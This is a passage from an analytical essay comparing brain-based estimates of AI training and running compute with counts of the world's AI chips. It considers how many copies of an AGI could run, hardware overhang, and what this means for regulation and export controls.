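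*The Adolescence of Technology*, by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, implies a ratio in between. Amodei expects that the resources used to train a powerful AI could run millions of copies of it, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. If he means the same computers and training takes three months, a million copies would do 2.5 to 25 million years of human-speed work in that time.

The human ratio may be so low partly because babies don't start from nothing. Cotra suggests that evolution may have given them an intuitive grasp of faces, the structure of language and the behaviour of objects. Byrnes doubts that the inborn part is very complicated, and thinks a small team of programmers could reproduce it with some trial and error. The human genome holds only about 750 MB of data, which limits how much detail it can specify.

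Byrnes passes on, without endorsing it, Carl Shulman's suggestion that a human lifetime is too short to train a brain of that size. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that training makes the best use of a given amount of arithmetic at about 20 tokens per parameter. If each of the brain's 1e14 synapses counts as a parameter, the ideal amount is 2e15 tokens, which would take 21 million years at 3 tokens a second. Early humans died long before they could get that much experience, so evolution may have favoured an oversized brain that could learn a lot from little experience. A developer can choose a smaller model and train it for longer, which makes the ratio much higher.

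Byrnes thinks this is partly right but doubts that it explains most of the gap. He believes the brain stores much less information than its synapse count suggests. With 1e11 parameters, or one for each byte of his 100 GB limit, the ideal period falls to about 21,000 years, which accounts for less than half of the gap, measured in orders of magnitude. He also thinks people's skills level off in a way that doesn't fit the argument. And he thinks the cortex learns so differently from a language model that the Chinchilla rule may not apply to it.

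A gaming card can do the 1e14 FLOP/s that Karnofsky assumes for running the system. At the higher of the two ratios, a million H100s at 40% utilisation would need 79 years to train it. If the ratio is 20, training would take about 6e22 FLOP, a fifth of what GPT-3's training took.

### The anchors in Cotra's forecast

Cotra wanted to know when a developer could afford to train a transformative model. She first estimated how much computation training one would take with 2020 methods, using six comparisons with biology that she called anchors.

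The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain does while growing up. She assumed 1e15 FLOP/s, in line with Carlsmith's estimate:

> 1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP

She didn't expect developers to match this, because existing models needed far more experience than a person and, by a rough measure, human inventions tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture as their natural counterparts. So she raised the median a thousandfold, to 1e27, and admitted that the factor was somewhat arbitrary. The median in Epoch AI's summary is 1e28, presumably because she then ruled out amounts of computation that companies had already tried.

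The evolution anchor is the computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons, about 1e16 seconds ago. Tiny worms called nematodes account for much of it. Cotra assumed 1e21 of them alive at any time, each doing 1e4 FLOP/s:

> 1e16 seconds × 1e21 worms × 1e4 FLOP/s = 1e41 FLOP

The other four anchors start from a model that runs at about 1e16 FLOP/s, ten times her estimate for the brain. Three of them differ in what she called the horizon, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one learning to run a company might not get it for years. The longer the horizon, the more computation each example takes.

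| Anchor | Assumption | Median FLOP | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human upbringing, raised about 1,000-fold | 1e27 to 1e28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Feedback within 17 minutes | 1e32 | 20% |
| Genome | Only as many parameters as the genome has bytes; feedback takes years | 1e33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback within 12 days | 3e34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback takes up to 32 years | 1e37 | 15% |
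| Evolution | All animal nervous systems | 1e41 | 10% |

She assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that even the evolution anchor was too low. She then projected chip prices, spending and improvements in algorithms, and estimated a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI.

Two years later, Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gave a 35% probability of transformative AI by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of around 2040. She had lowered her bar for what counts as transformative, become more hopeful about training with short horizons, and seen faster progress than she expected. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay, finds that she predicted spending and chip prices quite well, and that her main error was underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. The essay estimates that effective training computation, which combines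 more arithmetic with better algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she had forecast.

### Training runs larger than a lifetime

The next table shows how long a million H100-equivalents would take to do various amounts of computation at 40% utilisation, or 4e20 FLOP/s. According to Epoch AI's trend, the largest single site reached about a million H100-equivalents in mid-2026.

| Computation | FLOP | Time on a million H100s |
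|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3e23 | 13 minutes |
| Lifetime anchor, before Cotra's adjustment | 1e24 | 42 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 2e25 | 14 hours |
| Grok 4 | 5e26 | 2 weeks |
| Lifetime anchor, after adjustment | 1e27 | 1 month |
| Karnofsky's assumption | 1e30 | 79 years |
| Short-horizon anchor | 1e32 | 8,000 years |
| Evolution anchor | 1e41 | 8 trillion years |

These times cover only the arithmetic. A developer couldn't train a model in 42 minutes, because the adjustments to the parameters have to be made one after another.

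GPT-4's figure is an estimate because OpenAI hasn't published one. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model of similar scale, took 1.6e25 operations. The largest training run Epoch AI has estimated is xAI's Grok 4. The computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Grok 3, in February 2025, was the first model above 1e26 operations, and Epoch AI expects about 30 by the start of 2027.

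If the brain does 1e15 FLOP/s, training GPT-4 took about 20 times as much computation as a human upbringing, and training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much. Yet people don't agree that either is an AGI. Shulman's argument can't explain this, because it holds that the brain divides its computation badly between size and experience, so a well-planned language model should get more out of the 1e24 FLOP in a human upbringing. If people still learn more from that amount of computation, the most likely reasons are a better learning algorithm, a useful inborn structure or better experience to learn from.

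Another possibility is that the brain does more computation than Carlsmith thinks. At 1e17 FLOP/s, the top of his mechanistic range, a brain performs 1e26 FLOP over a lifetime, and training Grok 4 took only five times that. At 1e21 FLOP/s, the lifetime total is 1e30 FLOP, far more than any known training run has used. It is also possible that Chen and colleagues are right that current models are AGI, in which case training runs that exceeded the lifetime anchor have already produced AGI.

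Cotra expected the lifetime anchor to fail. She argued in 2020 that if a run of 1e23 FLOP or a little more were enough, some company would already have done it, since AlphaStar's training had cost only about $1 million. Companies have now used thousands of times as much computation as AlphaStar needed. Her anchors assume the algorithms of 2020. If algorithms improved threefold a year, as the Astral Codex Ten essay estimates, Grok 4's training in 2025 was equivalent to about 1e29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is above even the adjusted lifetime anchor but about a thousand times below the short-horizon one.

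It may still be possible to train an AGI with 1e24 FLOP, though present methods haven't used that amount to produce a system that everyone accepts as AGI. A developer who found a training method as good as the brain's would already have enough hardware to use it.

### Searching for the algorithm with bigger computers

Moravec regarded hardware as the main thing holding AI back, and called computer power "the pacing factor for AI" in a reply quoted in Carlsmith's report. He also thought a large computer could be used to evolve algorithms. A program could generate many variants, test them and make further variants of the best ones, so nobody would have to understand intelligence in advance.

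Simply repeating evolution would take far too much computing if Cotra's estimate of 1e41 is anywhere near right, and that figure leaves out the computing needed to simulate the world the animals lived in. But there are obvious ways to use less. Natural populations were as large as their food supply allowed, which is probably far larger than a search needs, and an animal's survival often depended more on luck than on intelligence. Cotra also points out that AlphaStar's whole training run was equivalent to less than one second of evolution. At evolution's rate of progress, it should have been about as capable as a primitive jellyfish.

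Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a more general argument in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He described how researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had built their own knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but search and learning, general methods that could use more computation, eventually did much better. Sutton concluded that researchers should stop trying to write down what people know and work on methods that keep improving as computers get faster.

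The history of neural networks supports Sutton. Epoch AI notes that many of the algorithms behind recent successes were decades old and became competitive only once researchers had enough computing power. The algorithm for AGI could likewise have been published already, without anyone being able to tell that it works. But in Sutton's examples somebody had already found a good general method, so they don't show that more hardware produces one. The chess programs described earlier also improved more from better software than from faster computers.

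Hardware helps most directly by letting developers run experiments. Most new ideas fail, and a developer has to train a model to find out whether one works. Josh You of Epoch AI says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that leading companies put a lot of their computing into working out which training methods are best. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic explains in the same article that a company wants to be sure of its algorithm before committing to a long and expensive training run.

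According to Transformer, xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but it didn't do markedly better in assessments than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements its competitors had made, which would fit the view that experiments can be worth more than a bigger final training run.

The largest companies can now test ideas at a scale that was recently the limit for a finished product. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one site could complete that many runs each month, and expected a Microsoft site to complete more than 225 a month by the end of 2027. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, so a researcher limited to small models could have badly underestimated it.

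This is good evidence that companies find large experiments worth paying for. It is much weaker evidence that the number of chips limits the pace of discovery, because it doesn't show how much that pace would change with twice or half as many.

### What a small group could do with few chips

Byrnes thinks a missing idea could easily come from a start-up or a university. People collectively run far more experiments on small clusters than on giant ones. If someone found an algorithm that improved much faster with scale, they might try to get it to human level on the machines they had, without first adapting it for the world's biggest cluster.

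Discovering a better method has sometimes taken only modest hardware. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, the image classifier that began the current boom in neural networks, on two gaming cards in less than a week. In 2017 Google researchers trained the large version of the original transformer on eight chips in three and a half days. Both models showed their advantage over earlier methods on this hardware, though turning the transformer into GPT-4 took vastly more computing.

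Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected to Cotra's forecast on similar grounds. He expected a new approach to make her calculations irrelevant, much as building an aeroplane in 1900 would have required new methods rather than more spending on existing ones. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that this has not happened so far, and that progress has come mostly from more computation and steadily better algorithms. That makes it less likely that AGI depends on a sudden new idea, though the record covers only six years.

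Whether a small group could go on to train an AGI itself depends on how much more computing training takes than running. If Byrnes is right about both the 1e14 FLOP/s and the factor of 20, eight H100s at 40% utilisation would do the 6e22 FLOP of training in about seven and a half months. At $2 per chip-hour, this would cost about $90,000, which many university departments could afford. The learner would go through experience about 32 times as fast as a person, so that experience would have to come from text, recordings or simulations.

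The group would also have to pay for failed attempts. A thousand full-length attempts would cost $90 million, although researchers can usually abandon a bad idea early or test it on a smaller model. If the ratio is several hundred million instead, a small group couldn't use even a perfect description of the algorithm until someone with a far larger computer had trained it. After that, anyone with a copy of the parameters would need only a machine that could run them. Byrnes expects copies to leak sooner or later.

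## How many copies the world's chips could run

Once working AGI software exists, the chips already in service limit how many copies can run. That limit could be about 20 copies or 200 million, depending on how much hardware each copy needs.

### Counting the chips

Epoch AI's first count of the world's AI chips, in January 2026, came to more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025.

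Chipmakers don't publish full sales figures, so most of the count comes from financial reports. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains the method for each company. For Nvidia, it divides the company's quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware among the chip models, using the company's comments, and then divides each share by an estimated price. The results can be checked against Nvidia's statement that it had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next by October 2025. The match isn't perfect, since the method assigns about $126 billion of revenue to the H100's generation, while Nvidia's chief executive gave a figure of $100 billion.

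The estimate for Google's TPUs is based on the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies the chips to Google, and on a price estimated from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. The estimate for Amazon is based on two data centres with a total of about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips, and on the assumption that these are roughly half of all the Trainium2 chips in use.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts every chip to H100-equivalents by its peak speed at 8 bits. Google's TPU v7 is 2.3 times as fast as an H100 at that precision, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100s. Most of the estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The count covers only the five largest designers of AI chips, leaves out gaming cards, and doesn't subtract retired chips.

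The count also includes chips that have not yet been installed. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

The stock has grown a lot since then. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and total capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. Applied to a stock of 20 million at the end of 2025, including about 4 million sold in the last quarter, either rate gives roughly 50 million by the end of 2026. An older Epoch AI figure of 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022 includes the rush to buy H100s in 2023.

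### Dividing by arithmetic

Twenty million H100-equivalents can do about 2e22 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. The table divides that by several of the brain estimates.

| FLOP/s per copy | Source of the figure | Copies at peak speed | Copies at 10% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e14 | Byrnes's upper bound | 200 million | 20 million |
| 1e15 | Carlsmith's "probably enough" | 20 million | 2 million |
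| 1e17 | Top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| 1e21 | Dettmers | 20 | 2 |

The last column is more realistic for present software, since Dan Fu says utilisation during inference is often below 10%. By the end of 2026, all the numbers should be about 2.5 times as high. The chips could run about twice as many copies of a program that needs only 8-bit arithmetic.

As Nvidia's Rubin chips spread, the world total in H100-equivalents will increasingly overstate how much 16-bit arithmetic is available. A Rubin chip counts as nine H100s based on its 8-bit speed, but it is only four times as fast as an H100 at 16 bits. This hasn't affected the figures above because Nvidia had not yet recorded any Rubin sales by July 2026, according to Epoch AI.

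A copy could also do more work than one employee if it can work around the clock. A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time employee works about 2,000 of them, so two million copies at human speed would work as many hours as nearly 9 million employees.

### Dividing by memory

Twenty million H100s with 80 GB each would have 1.6e18 bytes of memory. That is enough for 16 million copies if each needs its own 100 GB, Byrnes's upper limit for what a brain holds, but only 16,000 if each needs 100 TB, the estimate from counting synapses.

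Many newer chips have more memory than the H100, but most of them are also faster, so they count as more than one H100-equivalent. What matters is the memory per H100-equivalent:

| Chip | H100-equivalents | Memory | Memory per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 80 GB | 80 GB |
| H200 | 1 | 141 GB | 141 GB |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2.3 | 192 GB | 84 GB |
| Rubin | 8.8 | 288 GB | 33 GB |

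Amazon's Trainium2, with about two-thirds of an H100's speed and half a B200's memory, has around 145 GB per H100-equivalent. The average for the chips sold by the end of 2025 is therefore probably above 80 GB, perhaps 100 GB. That would raise the totals to 20 million small stores or 20,000 large ones. The correction is small, and Rubin will push the average down again, so if each copy needs its own store, the number of copies will grow more slowly than the number of H100-equivalents.

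These totals cover only the memory attached to AI chips. A brain-like program that rarely reads each byte could keep most of its data in ordinary server memory, so 16,000 isn't a firm limit.

Copies that use the same, unchanging parameters can share one stored set of them, so each copy needs its own memory only for its current work. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory and enough computing power to run 80 copies at 1e14 FLOP/s each. If the shared parameters take up 100 GB, 540 GB remains, or just under 7 GB for each copy. If each copy instead needed 43 GB for its history, as Llama 3 does at 128,000 tokens, only 12 would fit. The world's chips could then run about 30 million copies instead of 200 million.

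Sharing a 100 TB store helps less, because bandwidth is still limited. In the estimate based on synapses, each copy fetches about 1e14 bytes a second. Twenty million H100s can fetch a total of 6.7e19 bytes a second, enough for about 670,000 copies. More could run only if many copies needed the same bytes at the same time, which would seldom happen in a program that looks up only the connections each thought requires.

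Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run present-day AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity, measured in H100-equivalents, grew 2.6-fold. The agent estimate accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. On those figures, the average H100-equivalent could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

### What published estimates assume

Published estimates of how many digital workers could exist differ mainly in how much computation is assumed per worker. In a 2022 essay, Holden Karnofsky assumed 1e14 FLOP/s per worker, which is at the low end, and a training run of 1e30 FLOP. He concluded that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year.

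Karnofsky's estimate is close to the 200 million copies in the first row of the table above, but he had a single developer in mind. A computer that did 1e30 FLOP in a year would need to run at 3e22 FLOP/s, more than the combined speed of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. His estimate is therefore reasonable for the whole world if 1e14 FLOP/s is enough to run one copy, but no single developer has nearly that much hardware.

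Dario Amodei expects millions of copies, each running at 10 to 100 times human speed, which implies a similar figure per copy. If the developer has a million H100-equivalents, about as many as the largest single site in mid-2026, running a million copies at ten times human speed would leave 1e14 FLOP/s for the equivalent of one human-speed worker. At 100 times human speed, it would leave 1e13. Amodei is assuming either much larger sites or an AGI that needs less arithmetic than nearly all the brain estimates suggest. Today's models give the second assumption some support, since Mistral Large 4 needs only 5.2e12 FLOP/s to write at 17 times the speed of speech.

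GATE, Epoch AI's model of how automation could affect the economy, assumes that each human-level worker needs much more computing power, at least 1e24 FLOP a year (about 3e16 FLOP/s). The chips sold by the end of 2025 could run at most 630,000 such workers, about 300 times fewer than under Karnofsky's assumption. They would add a lot to any one profession but very little to the world's labour force.

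AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written to accompany a scenario of very rapid AI progress, predicts that the supply of chips will grow from 10 million to 100 million H100-equivalents in the three years to the end of 2027, or about 2.25-fold a year. At that rate, there would be about 22 million at the end of 2025, close to Epoch AI's later estimate of 20 million. The forecast estimates how many AI research agents a company could run from memory bandwidth, which is a better measure for language models than arithmetic speed. If its prediction for 2027 is right, the world's chips could then run five times as many copies as the first table shows.

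A single company has far fewer chips than the world. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity each of five leading developers used at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
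| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

With its chips running at peak speed, OpenAI could have run 17 million copies if each needed 1e14 FLOP/s, 17,000 at 1e17, or one at 1e21. It used about half of its capacity in 2025 for research and training, so running that many copies would have meant stopping all other work, including work on a better version.

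### The argument over hardware overhang

People worry about a hardware overhang because AGIs could multiply quickly once someone had the software. Copying a program takes hours, while raising and educating new workers takes decades and building new factories takes years. If one copy needed 1e14 FLOP/s, the number of AGIs could go from none to millions as fast as companies could switch their chips to running them.

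Others expect the first AGI to need so much hardware that only a few copies could run. If a developer can reach a new ability a year early by spending a thousand times as much on each answer, the publicity and the evidence that the method works are good reasons to do it. OpenAI did something like this when it spent about $3,000 per task on the ARC-AGI puzzles. On this view, the first AGI will need about as much computing power as the largest cluster can provide, because developers who have a bigger cluster will use it, and so there would be no overhang at first.

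The relation between training and running helps to decide between these views. A developer that has just trained a model has the computers it trained on. If training took three months, those computers can do four times as much arithmetic in a year as the training run required. So they can run four times as many copies as the ratio of training to a year's use:

- With Byrnes's ratio of 20 for a human upbringing, they can run 80 copies.
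- With GPT-3's ratio of 9,500, they can run 38,000.
- With Llama 3's ratio of nearly 500,000, they can run almost 2 million.

The calculation assumes the same utilisation for training and running, enough memory, and copies that each process 3 tokens a second. If the system wrote a thousand tokens of reasoning for every token of useful output, the 2 million copies would fall to 2,000. But one copy of a model trained the way Llama 3 was could hardly use the whole cluster it was trained on. The first AGI would need that much hardware per copy only if it were very different from current models, either reasoning at enormous length or learning so efficiently that it needed little training.

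Even if the first version filled a cluster, the number of copies would probably rise quickly. Gundlach and colleagues found that better models and better ways of running them cut costs on the same hardware a little over threefold a year. Combined with 2.6-fold annual growth in H100-equivalents, this would allow about eight times as many copies each year. At that rate, 20 copies worldwide could become a million in a little over five years. Unlike an overnight jump, this would give governments and employers time to react.

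An overhang also matters less if slightly weaker systems come first and already occupy the chips, which is roughly the situation now. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. The first AGI would then replace millions of agents that were nearly as good, so the change at its release might be modest. However, replacing one model with another of similar size is easy, because the chips, customers and serving software are already in place.

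The overhang also comes up in arguments about pausing AI development. If researchers stopped improving the software for two years while chip sales continued at the present rate, nearly seven times as many copies could run when they resumed. A pause might therefore make the eventual change more abrupt. But companies buy chips largely because they expect to make money from better AI. Epoch AI notes that spending on AI hardware and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year and already takes up most of the largest buyers' operating profits. These companies would be unlikely to keep spending so much during a long pause, so the number of chips would probably grow more slowly.

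### Who has the chips and what they use them for

The first developer of an AGI would control only part of the world's chips. OpenAI used an estimated 10 to 15% of the capacity in operation at the end of 2025, and the five developers in the table together probably used less than half. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone had about a quarter, mostly in its own TPUs.

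This concentration could speed up a changeover, because a developer would need agreements with only a few companies. OpenAI and Anthropic already rent nearly all their computing capacity from such companies. Chips can also move quickly from one developer to another. For example, xAI built Colossus 1, a Memphis site with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, for its own models. In 2026 it agreed to rent the whole site and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, a direct competitor, for up to $15 billion a year.

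But the owners have other profitable uses for their chips. Meta needs many of them to choose the posts and advertisements people see on Instagram. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, much of it for outside customers. An AGI developer would have to pay enough to displace these uses.

The Colossus deal gives an idea of the price of computing. If the $15 billion paid for Colossus 1 alone, the price would be $5.70 an hour per H100-equivalent, but the deal also covers part of Colossus 2, so the true price is lower. At $5 an hour per H100-equivalent and 10% utilisation, a copy that needed 1e15 FLOP/s would cost $50 an hour, which an employer might well pay for the work of a good engineer. A copy that needed 1e17 would cost $5,000 an hour, and few people's work is worth that much. A copy that needed 1e14 would cost $5 an hour, and people running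 AGIs could outbid most other users of the chips until the growing number of AGIs pushed rents up or wages down.

The differences between chips are a smaller obstacle. Programs written for Nvidia's chips must be adapted to run efficiently on Google's or Amazon's. Anthropic already uses all three, so a well-funded developer can do this, though it takes time.

Electricity limits the number of new chips more than it limits the use of existing ones. When the count stood at 15 million, the chips alone would have drawn over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average consumption, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The buildings and servers around them roughly double that. But a running chip already has a power supply, and switching it to an AGI from other work takes little or no extra electricity. Epoch AI puts the average consumption of large AI data centres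 at 60 to 80% of their capacity, so existing chips could be used only a little more heavily.

Most of the chips are also in the United States. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports an estimate from customs records that 72% of the capacity added since 2022 ended up there and about 10% in China. The United States could therefore run far more copies of an early AGI than the rest of the world, at least until other countries bought more chips or rented them from abroad.

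### If one consumer chip is enough

If Byrnes is right in forecasting that a single gaming computer could run an AGI, regulation would be much harder, even if only a small fraction of the world's copies ran on such computers. A government that can inspect a few hundred data centres still can't inspect every home with a gaming card. Epoch AI's count doesn't include those cards.

Rules based on training compute would still work if training an AGI took far more computation than running it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP. A developer that needed 1e30 FLOP would be easy to spot. But if an AGI could learn as efficiently as a child, its training would take about 6e22 FLOP by Byrnes's figures, around 170 times less than the threshold. A regulator would have to identify such a system by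 its capabilities, because the project would be too small to stand out.

Export controls would also achieve less if an AGI needed little hardware, because even a small amount of smuggling could supply enough chips to run many copies. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Epoch AI cites an estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist that smugglers brought in more than 100,000 A100s and H100s in 2024. That is too few to close the gap in total computing capacity, but if they were all H100s, 100,000 of them could run a million copies at 1e14 FLOP/s each. They could run only a thousand copies at 1e17 FLOP/s each, and not even one at 1e21.

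Control over data centres might still let governments prevent a private group from secretly assembling a huge AGI workforce, even if they had no practical way to stop individuals from running a few copies. A criminal could run one AGI on a gaming computer, but running a million would take a million graphics cards, which would cost about $1.6 billion at the RTX 4090's original price, or a site the size of the first Colossus. Governments could notice purchases on that scale.

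Governments would therefore do best to act before anyone outside the developer had the parameters. They could require strong protection against theft, or forbid developers to publish the parameters of sufficiently capable models. Once copies were circulating, the remaining option would be to restrict hardware, for example by requiring new gaming cards to block certain programs. Such a rule would be hard to enforce and would not affect the cards people already own.

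If one copy needed 1e21 FLOP/s, every AGI would occupy one of the largest data centres in the world, and a regulator could track them all by watching a handful of sites. At 1e17 FLOP/s, a copy would still need about a hundred H100s running at full speed, so most copies would run in commercial data centres, and a rule requiring those data centres' operators to identify customers would cover nearly all of them.
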